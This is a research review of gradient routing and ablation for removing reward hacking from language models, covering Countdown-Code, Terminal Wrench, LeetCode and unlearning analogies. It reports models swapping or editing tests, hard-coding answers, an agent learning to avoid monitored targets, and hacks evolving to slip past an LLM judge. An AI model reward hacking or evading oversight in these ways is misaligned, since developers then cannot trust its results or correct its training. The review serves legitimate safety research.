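One of those methods penalised the agent for reaching Ghost under oversight. The agent learned to avoid Ghost under oversight and to head for a nearby Ghost without oversight, much as the penalised Countdown-Code model moved to a hack that its monitor couldn't detect. The other method discarded every unlabelled episode and failed to learn the task even with very long training. The penalised agent might have scored better if training had stopped before it learned to exploit the gaps in oversight, so part of the sixfold advantage may come from the length of the runs.

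Oversight labels good outcomes as well as bad ones, so these points can't be added to the curve for reward hacking to conclude that a label fraction of 5% is enough. If the agent reaches each target 1,000 times with 5% oversight, about 50 Ghost episodes train only the Ghost expert, and about 50 Diamond episodes train only the Diamond expert. The Diamond expert, which stays in the network, therefore gets examples that are certain to show the desired behaviour.

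A monitor for reward hacks does not identify which attempts are honest. With 1,000 hacks, 1,000 honest attempts and 5% of the hacks labelled, about 50 hacks train only the quarantined parameters. The other 950 hacks and the 1,000 honest attempts update both sets of parameters, and nobody knows which of these attempts are honest. Anchor updates on tasks without loopholes can partly make up for the lack of attempts known to be honest, if the developer can find such tasks.

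The scores can't be converted into hack rates either. Cloud and colleagues counted +1 for reaching Diamond and −1 for reaching Ghost, with less weight on longer routes. An agent that reaches neither target scores 0, and so does one that reaches both equally often and equally fast. The first agent's hack rate would be 0% and the second's would be 50%.

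## Residual hacking in coding tasks

Three studies have measured how much hacking remains after ablation in models trained to write code. Each tested only one label fraction, and their models, tasks and training methods differ, so their results should not be combined into a single curve of residual hacking against label fraction.

| Task | Share of hacks labelled | Hack rate before training | Residual with labels | Residual without labels |
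|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | About 93% (estimated) | 4.7% | 1.6% | About 22% |
| Terminal Wrench, prompt asks for hacks | 20% | About 30% | 0% | About 80% |
| Terminal Wrench, ordinary prompts | 20% | Below about 5% | Below about 5% | Below about 5% |
| LeetCode with replaceable tests | None | Close to zero | Not tested | 19.5% |

The gap between the last two columns is the effect of the labels.

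### Countdown-Code

The model that Ward and colleagues trained on Countdown-Code had already learned some hacking in a warm-up stage before reinforcement learning began. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), who designed the environment, devised this stage in *Countdown-Code*. They collected 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test, and trained smaller models to imitate them. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 190 of the solutions they kept, or 1.2%, were hacks. Ward and colleagues repeated this warm-up with Qwen3-8B, which afterwards hacked on 4.7% of attempts.

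Those 190 hacks had large effects later. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. After the warm-up, Qwen3-8B reached a hack rate of 80–90% during reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the hacks from the warm-up data of another susceptible model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout.

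They also varied the share of hacks, using sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 19% of the time with the lowest share and 45–52% with the other two. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three, though more slowly with the lowest. These models had no quarantined parameters, so the results show the effect of hacks under ordinary training. They suggest that the same number of missed hacks may do limited harm in one model but cause frequent hacking in another.

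Ward and colleagues warmed up Qwen3-8B before they added the two adapters. Anything it learned about hacking during the warm-up was in the frozen model, so ablation couldn't remove it.

#### The residual and its controls

Ward and colleagues repeated the routed run eight times. The residual averaged 1.6%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.5%. That is clearly below the starting rate, although they measured the starting model only once.

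On a version of the puzzle with no loophole, the ablated models solved 79.2%, compared with 60.2% before reinforcement learning, so damage to the model can't explain the low hack rate.

At the same learning rate, ablation left a hack rate of about 22% without routing and 1.6% with it, while honest performance was roughly the same. This difference is good evidence that the labels mattered. Three runs without anchor updates had an average residual hack rate of 0.4%.

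However, the tricks that the monitor couldn't detect stayed rare, so about 93% of hacks were labelled by the later stages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a monitor misses most hacks.

Some hacks reached the shared adapter. Training lasted 200 steps with at least 256 ordinary attempts per step, or at least 51,200 in all. If unflagged hacks stayed at around 2.7% of attempts, about 1,400 of them updated both adapters. That is over seven times the number in the warm-up data, though the two stages weight examples differently. It is mildly encouraging that so many unflagged hacks led to no visible increase in hacking.

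#### Why the other tricks stayed rare

One likely reason is that swapping the test already earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to find other hacks. The warm-up data may be another. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been through the warm-up, almost always replaced the test with one that returned "true". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. They conclude that the warm-up examples teach a particular way of cheating as well as a general tendency to cheat.

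Ward and colleagues' monitor therefore flagged the same trick that the warm-up favoured. A monitor that flagged only deleted checks would be a much harder test. Deleted checks made up 1.6 percentage points of the initial 4.7% hack rate, so the label fraction would start at about 34%. If swapped tests then rose to 38% of attempts and the other hacks stayed constant, the label fraction would fall to about 4%. The quarantined adapter would have few labelled examples, and none would show the trick the model mostly used.

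The blind spot was also artificial. As Khalifa and colleagues point out, every hack in Countdown-Code involves editing something other than the blank expression, so a program can catch them all by comparing the returned files with the originals. A developer with this task wouldn't need routing, but the experiment is useful as a model of tasks where no such check exists.

#### Comparison with methods that need no labels

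Ward and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, with instructions such as one to rewrite the test so that it always passes. In another method, preventative steering, they added a vector that encourages hacking to the model's internal activations during training and removed it afterwards. Both methods reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both left the model worse at the honest task than routing did.

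Part of routing's lead may come from tuning. Ward and colleagues chose the learning rate for routing and for steering separately, but gave inoculation prompting the same rate as the runs with no intervention.

Routing's lead over inoculation prompting disappeared when the researchers changed the task so that only half of the prompts allowed a hack. The other prompts included a statement that the test file was read-only, and edits to it earned no reward. All the methods then reached about the same honest performance, and inoculation prompting matched routing on hacking too. The model could practise honest work on half of the prompts however often it hacked on the rest. Where a developer can supply enough prompts that don't allow a hack, inoculation prompting may do just as well as routing, and it needs no monitor during training.

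#### Hacking on other coding problems

A model that stops hacking on Countdown-Code might still have learned a broader habit of hacking. To check, Ward and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, and on LeetCode. In both cases, the models could edit the tests, and the prompt layout was much like the one used in training. The table gives totals across the separate kinds of hack they report.

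| Model | Hack rate on HumanEval | Hack rate on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No intervention | 29% | 63% |
| Reward penalty | 7% | 39% |
| Ablation without routing | 3% | 25% |
| Routing, after ablation | 1.2% | 9.9% |

Only the routed models returned to their original hacking rates on both sets. The penalised models hacked more than three times as often on LeetCode as they had before training, mostly by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. A developer who checked the penalised models only for swapped tests would have measured a hacking rate of 0.4%.

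The HumanEval result is easier to interpret than the LeetCode result, because the routed runs used LeetCode problems without a loophole as anchors. Training on those problems alone lowered the LeetCode hack rate to about 9%, so it could account for much of the low LeetCode hack rate in the routed runs.

With four prompt layouts that differed more from the training layout, ablation also lowered performance on the coding problems by 3 to 7 percentage points. This drop doesn't appear in the main results.

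### Terminal Wrench

For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks for ones an agent could hack. In each task, an agent works through a computer's command line, for example to configure a server or train a model, and an automatic checker decides whether it succeeded. The researchers added a prompt telling the agent to get past the checker without doing the work as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more thorough round on the most promising tasks, they confirmed that 331 were hackable.

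The dataset contains 3,632 transcripts of hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 2,352 successful transcripts from agents that never saw the added prompt. In 62% of the hacks, the agent produced something that passed the tests but contained no meaningful logic. In others, it faked the expected output, read the answers from the checker's files or replaced system programs.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate these transcripts, using 232 of the tasks and keeping the other 99 for testing. Half of the training transcripts were hacks, and the researchers removed the added prompt from these so that they looked like responses to ordinary requests. They then labelled a random 20% of the hacks. The remaining data, which updated both adapters, was still about 44% hacks.

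If the training tasks have a proportional share of the transcripts, the model was trained on about 1,500 hacks, about 300 of them labelled. The transcripts were fixed, so the label fraction was 20% throughout. This makes Terminal Wrench the only coding result at a known, low label fraction.

#### When the prompt asks for hacks

Ward and colleagues tested each model on the 99 held-back tasks, once with ordinary prompts and once with the prompt Bercovich and colleagues had used to obtain hacks. With that prompt, the routed and ablated model hacked on none of the tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained only on the honest transcripts each hacked on about 30%. When every transcript updated both adapters, the ablated model hacked on about 80%.

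The routed model also solved about as many tasks correctly as the one trained on perfectly filtered data. Ward and colleagues read its transcripts and found that it always attempted an honest solution and never tried to hack.

Routing with 20% of the labels did better than filtering with all of them. Perfect filtering keeps a model from learning new hacks, but Qwen3-32B could already hack on request, and filtering did not remove that ability. The shared adapter in the routed model must have learned something that works against hacking.

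One possible explanation is that the quarantined adapter made hacks very likely during training, so the shared adapter had to push harder towards honest work to reproduce the honest transcripts. Ablation would then have left only that push. Nobody has tested this explanation.

A hack rate of zero is also not obviously the best result on this test. Ward and colleagues note that a model that doesn't hack when told to is failing to follow instructions, which might be a problem for a developer who wants to test a checker. The test is better evidence of how strongly training changed the model's tendencies than of how often users would encounter a hack.

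#### With ordinary prompts

The hack rate with ordinary prompts is closer to what a user would experience, but it is much less informative because nearly every method left it below about 5%. The exceptions were training with no intervention and filtering out only the labelled hacks, so routing seems to have done better than filtering at the same label fraction.

But ablation, which deletes an adapter, also brought the hacking rate below about 5% in a model trained without routing or labels. That model solved more tasks correctly than the routed one, so there is no evidence that the labels helped on ordinary prompts.

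#### How far to trust the zero

An observed rate of 0 out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. Even at that upper limit, the routed model's rate would be far below the untrained model's 30%.

That range covers only the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the test. Ward and colleagues trained one model per method, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between training runs.

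Another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored each transcript from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.8 counted as a hack. Ward and colleagues adjusted its instructions using 19 known hacks and 150 other labelled transcripts, a small sample given how varied the hacks are. They also read the transcripts themselves, which makes a large error unlikely for the routed model under the hacking prompt. For ordinary prompts, the differences are only a few percentage points, so errors by the judge could easily matter.

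#### Random labels and real monitors

Choosing labels at random favours routing, because the labelled set then contains every common kind of hack. Even the rarest category in the dataset, in which the agent presents an exploit as legitimate behaviour, accounts for about 1% of hacks, so about three of the 300 labelled examples would belong to it.

A real monitor might label more hacks but still miss some. Bercovich and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the transcripts and set a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. The monitor caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's comments and reasoning, but 44% when it could read only the commands and their results. Rewriting the comments to remove open mentions of hacking reduced detection most for hacks that resemble honest work, such as a crude method that happens to pass the tests. A developer using this monitor would label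 well over 20% of hacks, but the missed hacks would be disproportionately subtle.

#### Differences in style

The hacks and the honest transcripts may also differ in ways that have little to do with hacking, because only the agents that hacked had a prompt telling them to. Ward and colleagues describe removing this prompt from the training data, but the reasoning in the dataset's original hack transcripts refers to it, according to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026). If those references were left in, the quarantined adapter could have learned to respond to talk of testing a checker, which would appear in both labelled and unlabelled hacks.

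Absorption would then be easier than in a real training run, where honest and hacking attempts come from the same model under the same instructions. The hacking prompt in the final test would also closely match this style, since the same prompt produced the hacks. GPT-5.4's results suggest that the comments make hacks much easier to detect. The share of hacks it caught fell from 82% to 62% when Bercovich and colleagues rewrote the comments to remove explicit mentions of hacking.

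The dataset includes the rewritten transcripts, so repeating the experiment with them would be easy. Testing the existing model with a differently worded request to hack would be even easier.

### LeetCode without labels

This kind of style difference has already produced one misleading result. In 2026 the blogger wassname tried to use gradient routing without labelling any episodes, in an earlier version of the LeetCode environment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. A function called run_tests checks each solution, and the model can pass by defining its own run_tests, which replaces the real one. wassname used Qwen3-4B with two LoRAs, one to keep and one to delete.

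#### The placebo

The first idea was to label episodes using the model's own activations. wassname ran about 20 pairs of solutions through the model, each with one honest and one cheating solution, and averaged the differences in activations. This average is a steering vector, a direction in activation space that should point from honest work towards hacking. Episodes whose activations lay far enough in that direction would train only the quarantined LoRA.

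Routing followed by ablation seemed to eliminate reward hacking. The ablated model's hack rate on the test problems was 0%, compared with 32.3% for a model trained without routing.

wassname then repeated the run with a placebo, a direction computed from text about vampires and text about werewolves. That also gave a hack rate of zero. A completely random direction gave 9.4%. A distinction between two kinds of monster should be useless for finding reward hacks, so the near-perfect result had to have another cause.

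The cause was a shortcut to save computing time. Qwen3-4B takes a while to discover the loophole, so for the first 30 steps wassname added four ready-made hacks to each batch of about 32 attempts. These hacks were off-policy, meaning they came from a source other than the model in training, while the honest solutions were all the model's own. Almost any direction that reflected a difference in writing style could separate the two, so the routing depended on where a solution came from rather than whether it was a hack.

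Without the injected hacks, the steering vectors were poor detectors. wassname scored them with a version of the F-score that gives extra weight to avoiding false positives. None of the vectors made without labels scored above 0.5 out of 1, while the vampire placebo scored between 0.20 and 0.37. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69.

#### A biased starting point

wassname next gave up routing individual episodes and let every episode update both LoRAs. The only difference between the two was in their starting values. Using the same kind of paired solutions, wassname set the quarantined LoRA to respond to features typical of hacks and the other to respond to the opposite features. If absorption works as Cloud and colleagues proposed, later hacks should mainly strengthen the LoRA that already responds to them.

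With both LoRAs on, the trained model hacked on 52.9% of attempts. After ablation it hacked on 19.5%, a reduction of about 63%. It solved 17.2% of the problems honestly.

The most informative comparison reversed the starting values, so that the LoRA biased towards hacks was the one kept. If the bias were responsible for the reduction, deleting the other LoRA should have left most of the hacking, but residual hacking was only about 22%, with 15% of problems solved. wassname reads this as partial evidence that the direction of the bias matters. But the test set had only 32 problems, so the difference between 19.5% and 22% could easily be chance.

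Deleting half of the trained parameters may explain nearly all of the reduction. By default, wassname starts these experiments from a partly trained model, whose page, *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, gives a hack rate of about 6.6% during training. If the run began from that model, the equal-push version of the log-odds model gives the following result.

1. The starting rate of 6.6% has log-odds of −2.65, and the final rate of 52.9% has log-odds of +0.12.
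2. Training therefore added 2.77. With no labels, half of that, about 1.38, is in the LoRA that stays.
3. After ablation the log-odds are −2.65 + 1.38 = −1.27, which is a hack rate of about 22%.

This matches the reversed run and is close to the main one. The agreement shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the calculation is sensitive to the starting rate. According to the same page, the model hardly hacked on separate test problems. A starting rate of 1% would give a residual of about 10%. The calculation still shows that a 63% reduction can happen without absorption.

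The runs with biased starting values lasted only 30 steps, so they don't show whether the residual would have settled at this level. They are best seen as a rough measurement at a label fraction of zero, alongside the 22% that remained in Countdown-Code after ablation without routing. Neither result shows how quickly the residual would fall once a developer had a few labels.

### Replications and newer runs

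Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the routing results in Countdown-Code or Terminal Wrench. Newer work uses the same kinds of environment to test other methods.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also uses Countdown-Code, to test a method called VARL, which combines the ordinary reward with a learned one that favours answers resembling a set of demonstrations. About 10% of the demonstrations were hacks, but the model hacked very little and solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward. VARL has no quarantined parameters to ablate, so there is no residual hacking after ablation to compare, but the result shows that methods other than routing can also tolerate some undetected hacks in the data.

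The newer LeetCode experiments by Wong and colleagues give a better idea of what a realistic monitor would miss. They used a large language model as a judge and penalised the solutions it flagged. Among hacks in runs without a monitor, 5% had a block of explanation after the code, and 5% printed labelled test cases. In runs with the judge, those shares rose to 29% and 21%. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often than other hacks.

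Routing doesn't reward evasion, so such disguises might stay near 5% and the label fraction might fall less. This is untested, because every monitor in Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments was a simple rule.

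## Finer curves from removing knowledge in language models

The published sweep of reward hacking has four recall settings, and the coding experiments have one label fraction each. Experiments on removing knowledge from language models use the same basic procedure with many more fractions, so they show in more detail how a curve can bend between full labelling and none.

These curves are still only analogies for reward hacking. The training text is fixed, so the number of missed examples doesn't depend on what the model learns. The experimenters mostly remove labels at random, which leaves some labelled examples of everything the model has to forget. They also measure knowledge by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A high loss on the removed subject is a good result, unlike a high hack rate.

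### From full labelling to none

Cloud and colleagues published the earliest of these curves, from their attempt to make small models forget forest stories. About 80,000 of the 400,000 training stories were forest stories. The researchers varied the share of them that were labelled and trained at least five models at each setting.

They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed individual words according to how typical they were of forest stories. "Tree" appeared only in those stories, so they routed it fully. "Bird" was about four times as common there as elsewhere, so they routed it partly, and they hardly routed "the" at all. After ablation, they repaired the model with a few training steps on 64 stories from outside the forest set.

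When every forest story was labelled, the removal achieved by filtering best survived retraining on 64 forest stories. At every lower label fraction, routing removed more than filtering, both before and after retraining. DEMix, which has a separate expert for labelled stories, failed at all of those lower fractions.

A control model went through the same expansion, ablation and repair without any routing, and ablation had almost no effect on it. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, deleting one of two equal adapters removed much of the hacking even without labels. Here the deleted neurons were a small addition to a model that was learning everything from scratch, so the removal of knowledge from the routed model must have come from the routing.

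Routing also made the models worse at predicting the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed. Some of the high loss on forest stories at high label fractions therefore comes from general damage. A high loss can also mean that ablation has suppressed a few words while leaving the knowledge around them in place. In the sample stories that Cloud and colleagues printed, a model that had never seen forest stories was given an opening about an oak tree and turned the tree into a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread. A routed model, given an opening about a girl named Lily, had its characters find a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", with the word "tree" missing after "big".

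Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting each model's output probabilities before measuring its loss. When they removed Spanish, the filtered models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly if the filter missed even a few Spanish stories. With routing, the loss declined slowly, and they describe the change as minimal with up to 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. When 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) was unlabelled, the routed model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on none. But routing also weakened the model's English, which only reached the level that the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

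Shilov and colleagues also ran the 2024 version of routing on the same data. It left more knowledge of Spanish in the model whenever some labels were missing, and it did more damage to English. They attribute the difference to the older version covering only some layers and, even in those layers, letting labelled text change some of the weights that ablation keeps. A curve measured with one implementation may therefore not hold for another, even with the same data and label fraction.

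#### A curve with numbers

Both papers present these results as graphs, but Roland and colleagues also give numbers for a closely related curve, from their 26-million-parameter models with removable modules for story topics. They varied the share of labelled batches that also updated the core, from none to all. That share can stand in for the share of hacks left unlabelled.

The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.77 on a removed topic means the ablated model predicts text on that topic as well as an ordinary model did 77% of the way through training. The relearning column gives the ratio after brief further training on the removed topics.

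| Share of topic batches that update the core | Compute ratio after ablation | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Perfect filtering, for comparison | 0.78 | 0.87 |

A filtered model that never saw the topics scores 0.78, and measured against that floor, the curve was flat up to a missed share of 30%, where the score was 0.77. Without that floor, what remains looks roughly proportional to the share missed, since a straight line from 0.69 to 0.89 would pass through 0.75 at 30%, close to the measured score.

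The choice between these readings depends on why the ratio is so low at 0%. The core was also weaker on ordinary stories at 0%, with a ratio of 0.90 compared with 0.97 when it learned from every batch, so some of the apparent slope is a change in general ability. A reward-hacking curve could be ambiguous in the same way if the ablated model's competence changed with the label fraction.

At 100%, relearning brought the models almost back to the ordinary level. Most of the knowledge had evidently reached the core, even though the matching module was always on to absorb it.

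### False positives and poor classifiers

A real classifier misses some examples and wrongly flags others. Shilov and colleagues compared routing and filtering for Spanish removal across a grid of recall and false positive rates. At perfect recall, filtering could match routing. Over most of the rest of the grid, routing left the model substantially worse at Spanish than filtering did, and its advantage was greatest at recalls of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A realistic hack monitor might have recall in that range. The one Bercovich and colleagues tested did when it could read only commands and results.

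The peak shows where switching from filtering to routing helps most, which is not where the least Spanish remains. With perfect recall, filtering lets no Spanish through, so routing has nothing to improve on. With no recall, neither method has any correctly labelled Spanish to use. The difference between the two methods therefore has to shrink towards both ends, even if the amount of Spanish left after routing rises steadily as recall falls.

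Routing was worse than filtering at English across most of the grid. The penalty was largest when the classifier had high recall and few false positives, and it shrank as the classifier got worse. Routing therefore has the largest penalty and the smallest benefit for a developer with an excellent classifier.

High recall often comes with many false positives. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the target text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it discards over 8% of the training data. If the share is 8%, the false positive rate is about 5%, so even a low rate can discard a lot of harmless data when the target is rare.

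The grid makes routing look easier than it would be for hacking, because at every setting 10% of the English stories had a guaranteed correct label, and the models trained on those stories with the quarantined parameters switched off. The equivalent for hacking would be anchor tasks with no loophole.

### Real subjects and real labelling errors

Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, without adding artificial label errors. They labelled each article with only its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. An article classed as medicine can contain a lot of biology, so some biology was certainly unlabelled, but the amount is unknown.

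They compared routing with two filters, a weak one that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table converts each model's loss into the share of ordinary training compute that would produce the same loss.

| Subject | Routing, after ablation | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | About 5% | About 4% |
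| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General knowledge | 95% | 110% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because they were trained on other articles with the compute saved by leaving out biology. Routing removed the most biology knowledge while keeping much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The pattern was much the same when the researchers removed military topics instead.

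The result looks less impressive because the model was already poor at biology before ablation. With all its parameters on, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Labelled biology data could update just 64 neurons per layer and one attention head, and these had not learned the subject well.

Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser version that had four times as many quarantined neurons and let biology text also update the embeddings and some of the output weights. This model learned biology much better, reaching the equivalent of 70% of ordinary compute before ablation, but the knowledge was then harder to remove. After ablation, the model kept the equivalent of 12%, more than the 5% left by filtering.

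In reward hacking, the model has to learn the unwanted behaviour well to earn its reward. A low residual in Countdown-Code, where the model often swapped tests before ablation, is therefore more meaningful than a high biology loss in a model that had barely learned biology. However, the Countdown-Code result comes from a single label fraction.

#### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested incomplete labels on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained 400-million-parameter models with 50% of all labels removed, using three seeds per method. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as ordinary training data, as did a method that first trained a core model and then added a LoRA for each subject.

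With all four modules removed, the routed models had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. On ordinary text, the ratio was 0.96 for routing and 0.99 for filtering, so general damage can't explain much of the difference.

The 50% figure understates how often the core was trained on the removed subjects, because half of the labelled batches also updated it, as in the team's other experiments with these subjects. If training sampled labelled and unlabelled text equally often, only 25% of the subject text bypassed the core. Training sampled the labelled subjects three or four times as often as their share of the data, which could raise the proportion bypassing the core to about 40%. In either case, the core was trained on most of the text about the removed subjects.

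Training on unlabelled batches kept every module on and updated every parameter. The virology module could therefore respond to an unlabelled virology paper, which is the condition for absorption that DEMix lacks. Because every module was on, the experiment doesn't show that switching the right module on occasionally would be enough. Roland and colleagues had to make the core slightly smaller and the modules much smaller to get good results in this setting. They treat absorption as an explanation that still needs direct testing.

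### Leakage in larger models

Shilov and colleagues repeated the Spanish experiment with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Leakage per missed token fell as model size increased at every label fraction, so the low values described earlier come from the largest model.

It fell even though the quarantined share of the model shrank. Each model had 64 quarantined neurons per layer, an eighth of the neurons in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. In that research, the number of examples needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. Filters would then have to miss an ever smaller share of a growing dataset, while routing might tolerate more misses.

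Lower leakage doesn't guarantee that less Spanish remains in total, because the larger models also trained on more text. With the same batch size, the 64-million-parameter model took 33,120 steps and the 8-million-parameter model took 3,989, so for any given share of Spanish left unlabelled, the larger model saw about eight times as much of it. Its leakage would have to be less than about an eighth of the smaller model's for the equivalent amount of ordinary training to fall. Larger models also tend to learn more from each token. Leakage doesn't show this because it compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size.

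The trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, and the largest of these models is over 100 times smaller than the Qwen3-8B used in Countdown-Code. The adapters in that experiment were also attached to a frozen, fully trained model, so it isn't clear that "larger" would mean the same thing.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

If ablation leaves knowledge hidden in the model, a little further training should bring it back. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did.

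| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning applied after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Routing | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles a model's internal activations on text about a subject the model has already learned. The knowledge came back seven times faster after RMU than after routing, so measuring only the RMU model's loss would have badly overstated how much knowledge was gone.

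The routed model started with slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered ones, which might have slowed its recovery. To check, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the routed model's general knowledge. The routed model then recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

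In the children's-story experiment by Roland and colleagues, MaxEnt, another method of unlearning after training, left a compute ratio of 0.84. Relearning raised it to 0.98, almost the level of an ordinary model. With routing, when 30% of topic batches reached the core, the ratio recovered only to 0.86 after relearning.

A comparable test for hacking would put the ablated model back into an environment with a loophole and count the training steps until it hacked as often as it did before ablation. The starting model would need the same test, since it may also learn the hack quickly. If the ablated model got there faster, that would suggest that missed hacks had left something in the shared parameters that its hack rate didn't reveal. This matters to any developer who plans to continue training after ablation.

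### Missed examples that share a pattern

Spanish stories resemble one another, and so do swapped tests. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) studied how much such resemblance matters in image classifiers. They corrupted 1,000 training images and varied the discovery rate, the share of corrupted images that a developer has found, in ten steps from 10% to 100%.

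The experiments used three kinds of corruption. In one, random images received random wrong labels, so the errors had nothing in common. In another, images from two classes swapped labels. In the third and most regular, every corrupted image contained the same small visual trigger and had the same false label, so the classifier could learn the simple rule that the trigger means that label.

Retraining without the discovered images worked worse as the discovery rate fell, and the drop was larger and more sudden for more regular corruptions. With random errors, the model learns one wrong answer from each undiscovered image, but with the trigger, a few undiscovered images are enough for it to learn the rule, which it then applies to every image containing the trigger.

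Many reward hacks are more like the trigger. Swapping a test works on every puzzle, so a model that learns it from a few missed episodes can use it everywhere. This is a reason to expect filtering to fail early, and perhaps suddenly, for hacking. Routing would not necessarily fail in the same way, because the quarantined parameters should also learn a regular pattern more easily from labelled examples.

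REM is a repair that uses this idea after ordinary training has finished. It works as follows.

1. The developer adds new neurons to the trained classifier.
2. Further training pushes the original parameters away from the false labels on the discovered images.
3. The classifier then trains on all the images again to restore its accuracy. The discovered images all pass through one fixed group of the new neurons, while each remaining image passes through its own random group.
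4. The developer deletes the new neurons.

With half the trigger images discovered, the original parameters gave the false label to 99% of the corrupted images before repair. After five rounds of repair, this fell to about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes, and the rule had moved to the new neurons. Averaged over all discovery rates and corruptions, REM restored the correct answer on 81% of corrupted images, compared with 54% for retraining. Schoepf and colleagues report no sudden breakdown for REM at any discovery rate they tested.

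They also tested a method that needs no labels, in which each image has its own set of removable neurons throughout training. It handled random errors well but not the trigger. A pattern shared by many images ended up in the shared neurons, because training does not distinguish it from any other useful concept. This is discouraging for attempts to separate hacks without labels, since a hack that earns reward is also a useful pattern in training.

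The number of missed examples seems to matter as well as the share. In a version with different photographs and only 100 corrupted images, the other methods stayed effective against the trigger at lower discovery rates. At a 90% discovery rate, that version had 10 undiscovered images instead of 100. The different dataset may have contributed, but the result supports reporting the number of missed hacks alongside the label fraction.

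#### Labels that cover only part of a subject

In two language experiments, Cloud and colleagues routed a few chosen words but not related ones, which is closer to having a monitor with a blind spot.

In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. In the other, they tried to remove virology from a 700-million-parameter model by routing 20 words, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine".

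Ablation badly damaged the virology model, raising its loss even more on ordinary educational text than on hazardous biology. After some repair on ordinary text and brief retraining on two biology passages, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation only lowered the biology figure to 0.17, so the removal had spread well beyond those words.

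The comparison is uneven because the repair used more varied text than the retraining on two passages. The words also appear together in the same articles, so features learned for "virus" help predict the words around it. Different hacks may have much less in common. For example, a feature that helps a model replace a test may not help it change the numbers in a puzzle.

### What carries over to reward hacking

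Routing can beat filtering when labels are incomplete, and this is the result most likely to carry over. It holds for stories, a language and several technical subjects, and in a somewhat different form for image classifiers. Results on the toy reward-hacking tasks and Terminal Wrench are similar. A developer with a mediocre monitor has good reason to try routing before discarding flagged episodes.

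The label fractions themselves don't transfer, because the number of labelled examples may also matter. Shilov and colleagues had 718 million Spanish tokens, so even with 40% unlabelled, about 430 million still trained only the quarantined parameters, whereas Terminal Wrench had roughly 300 labelled hacks.

The largest difference is that reward changes the training data, whereas a model sees each unlabelled Spanish story once, however well it learns Spanish. If a hack that the monitor misses grows from 1% of attempts to 40%, each batch contains 40 times as many missed hacks. With a leakage of 0.01, these would train the shared parameters as much as the original number would with a leakage of 0.4.

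The feedback can also benefit the developer through preempted exploration, which probably helped keep undetectable hacks rare in Ward and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs. This effect has no equivalent in training on fixed text, so the knowledge experiments could understate how well routing works as well as overstate it.

Loss and hack rates also respond differently to the same change inside a model. If missed hacks raise the log-odds of hacking by 1, a model that hacked 1% of the time would hack 2.7% of the time, while one that hacked 27% of the time would reach 50%. Loss can therefore change smoothly with the label fraction while the hack rate hardly moves over one range of fractions and climbs quickly over the next.

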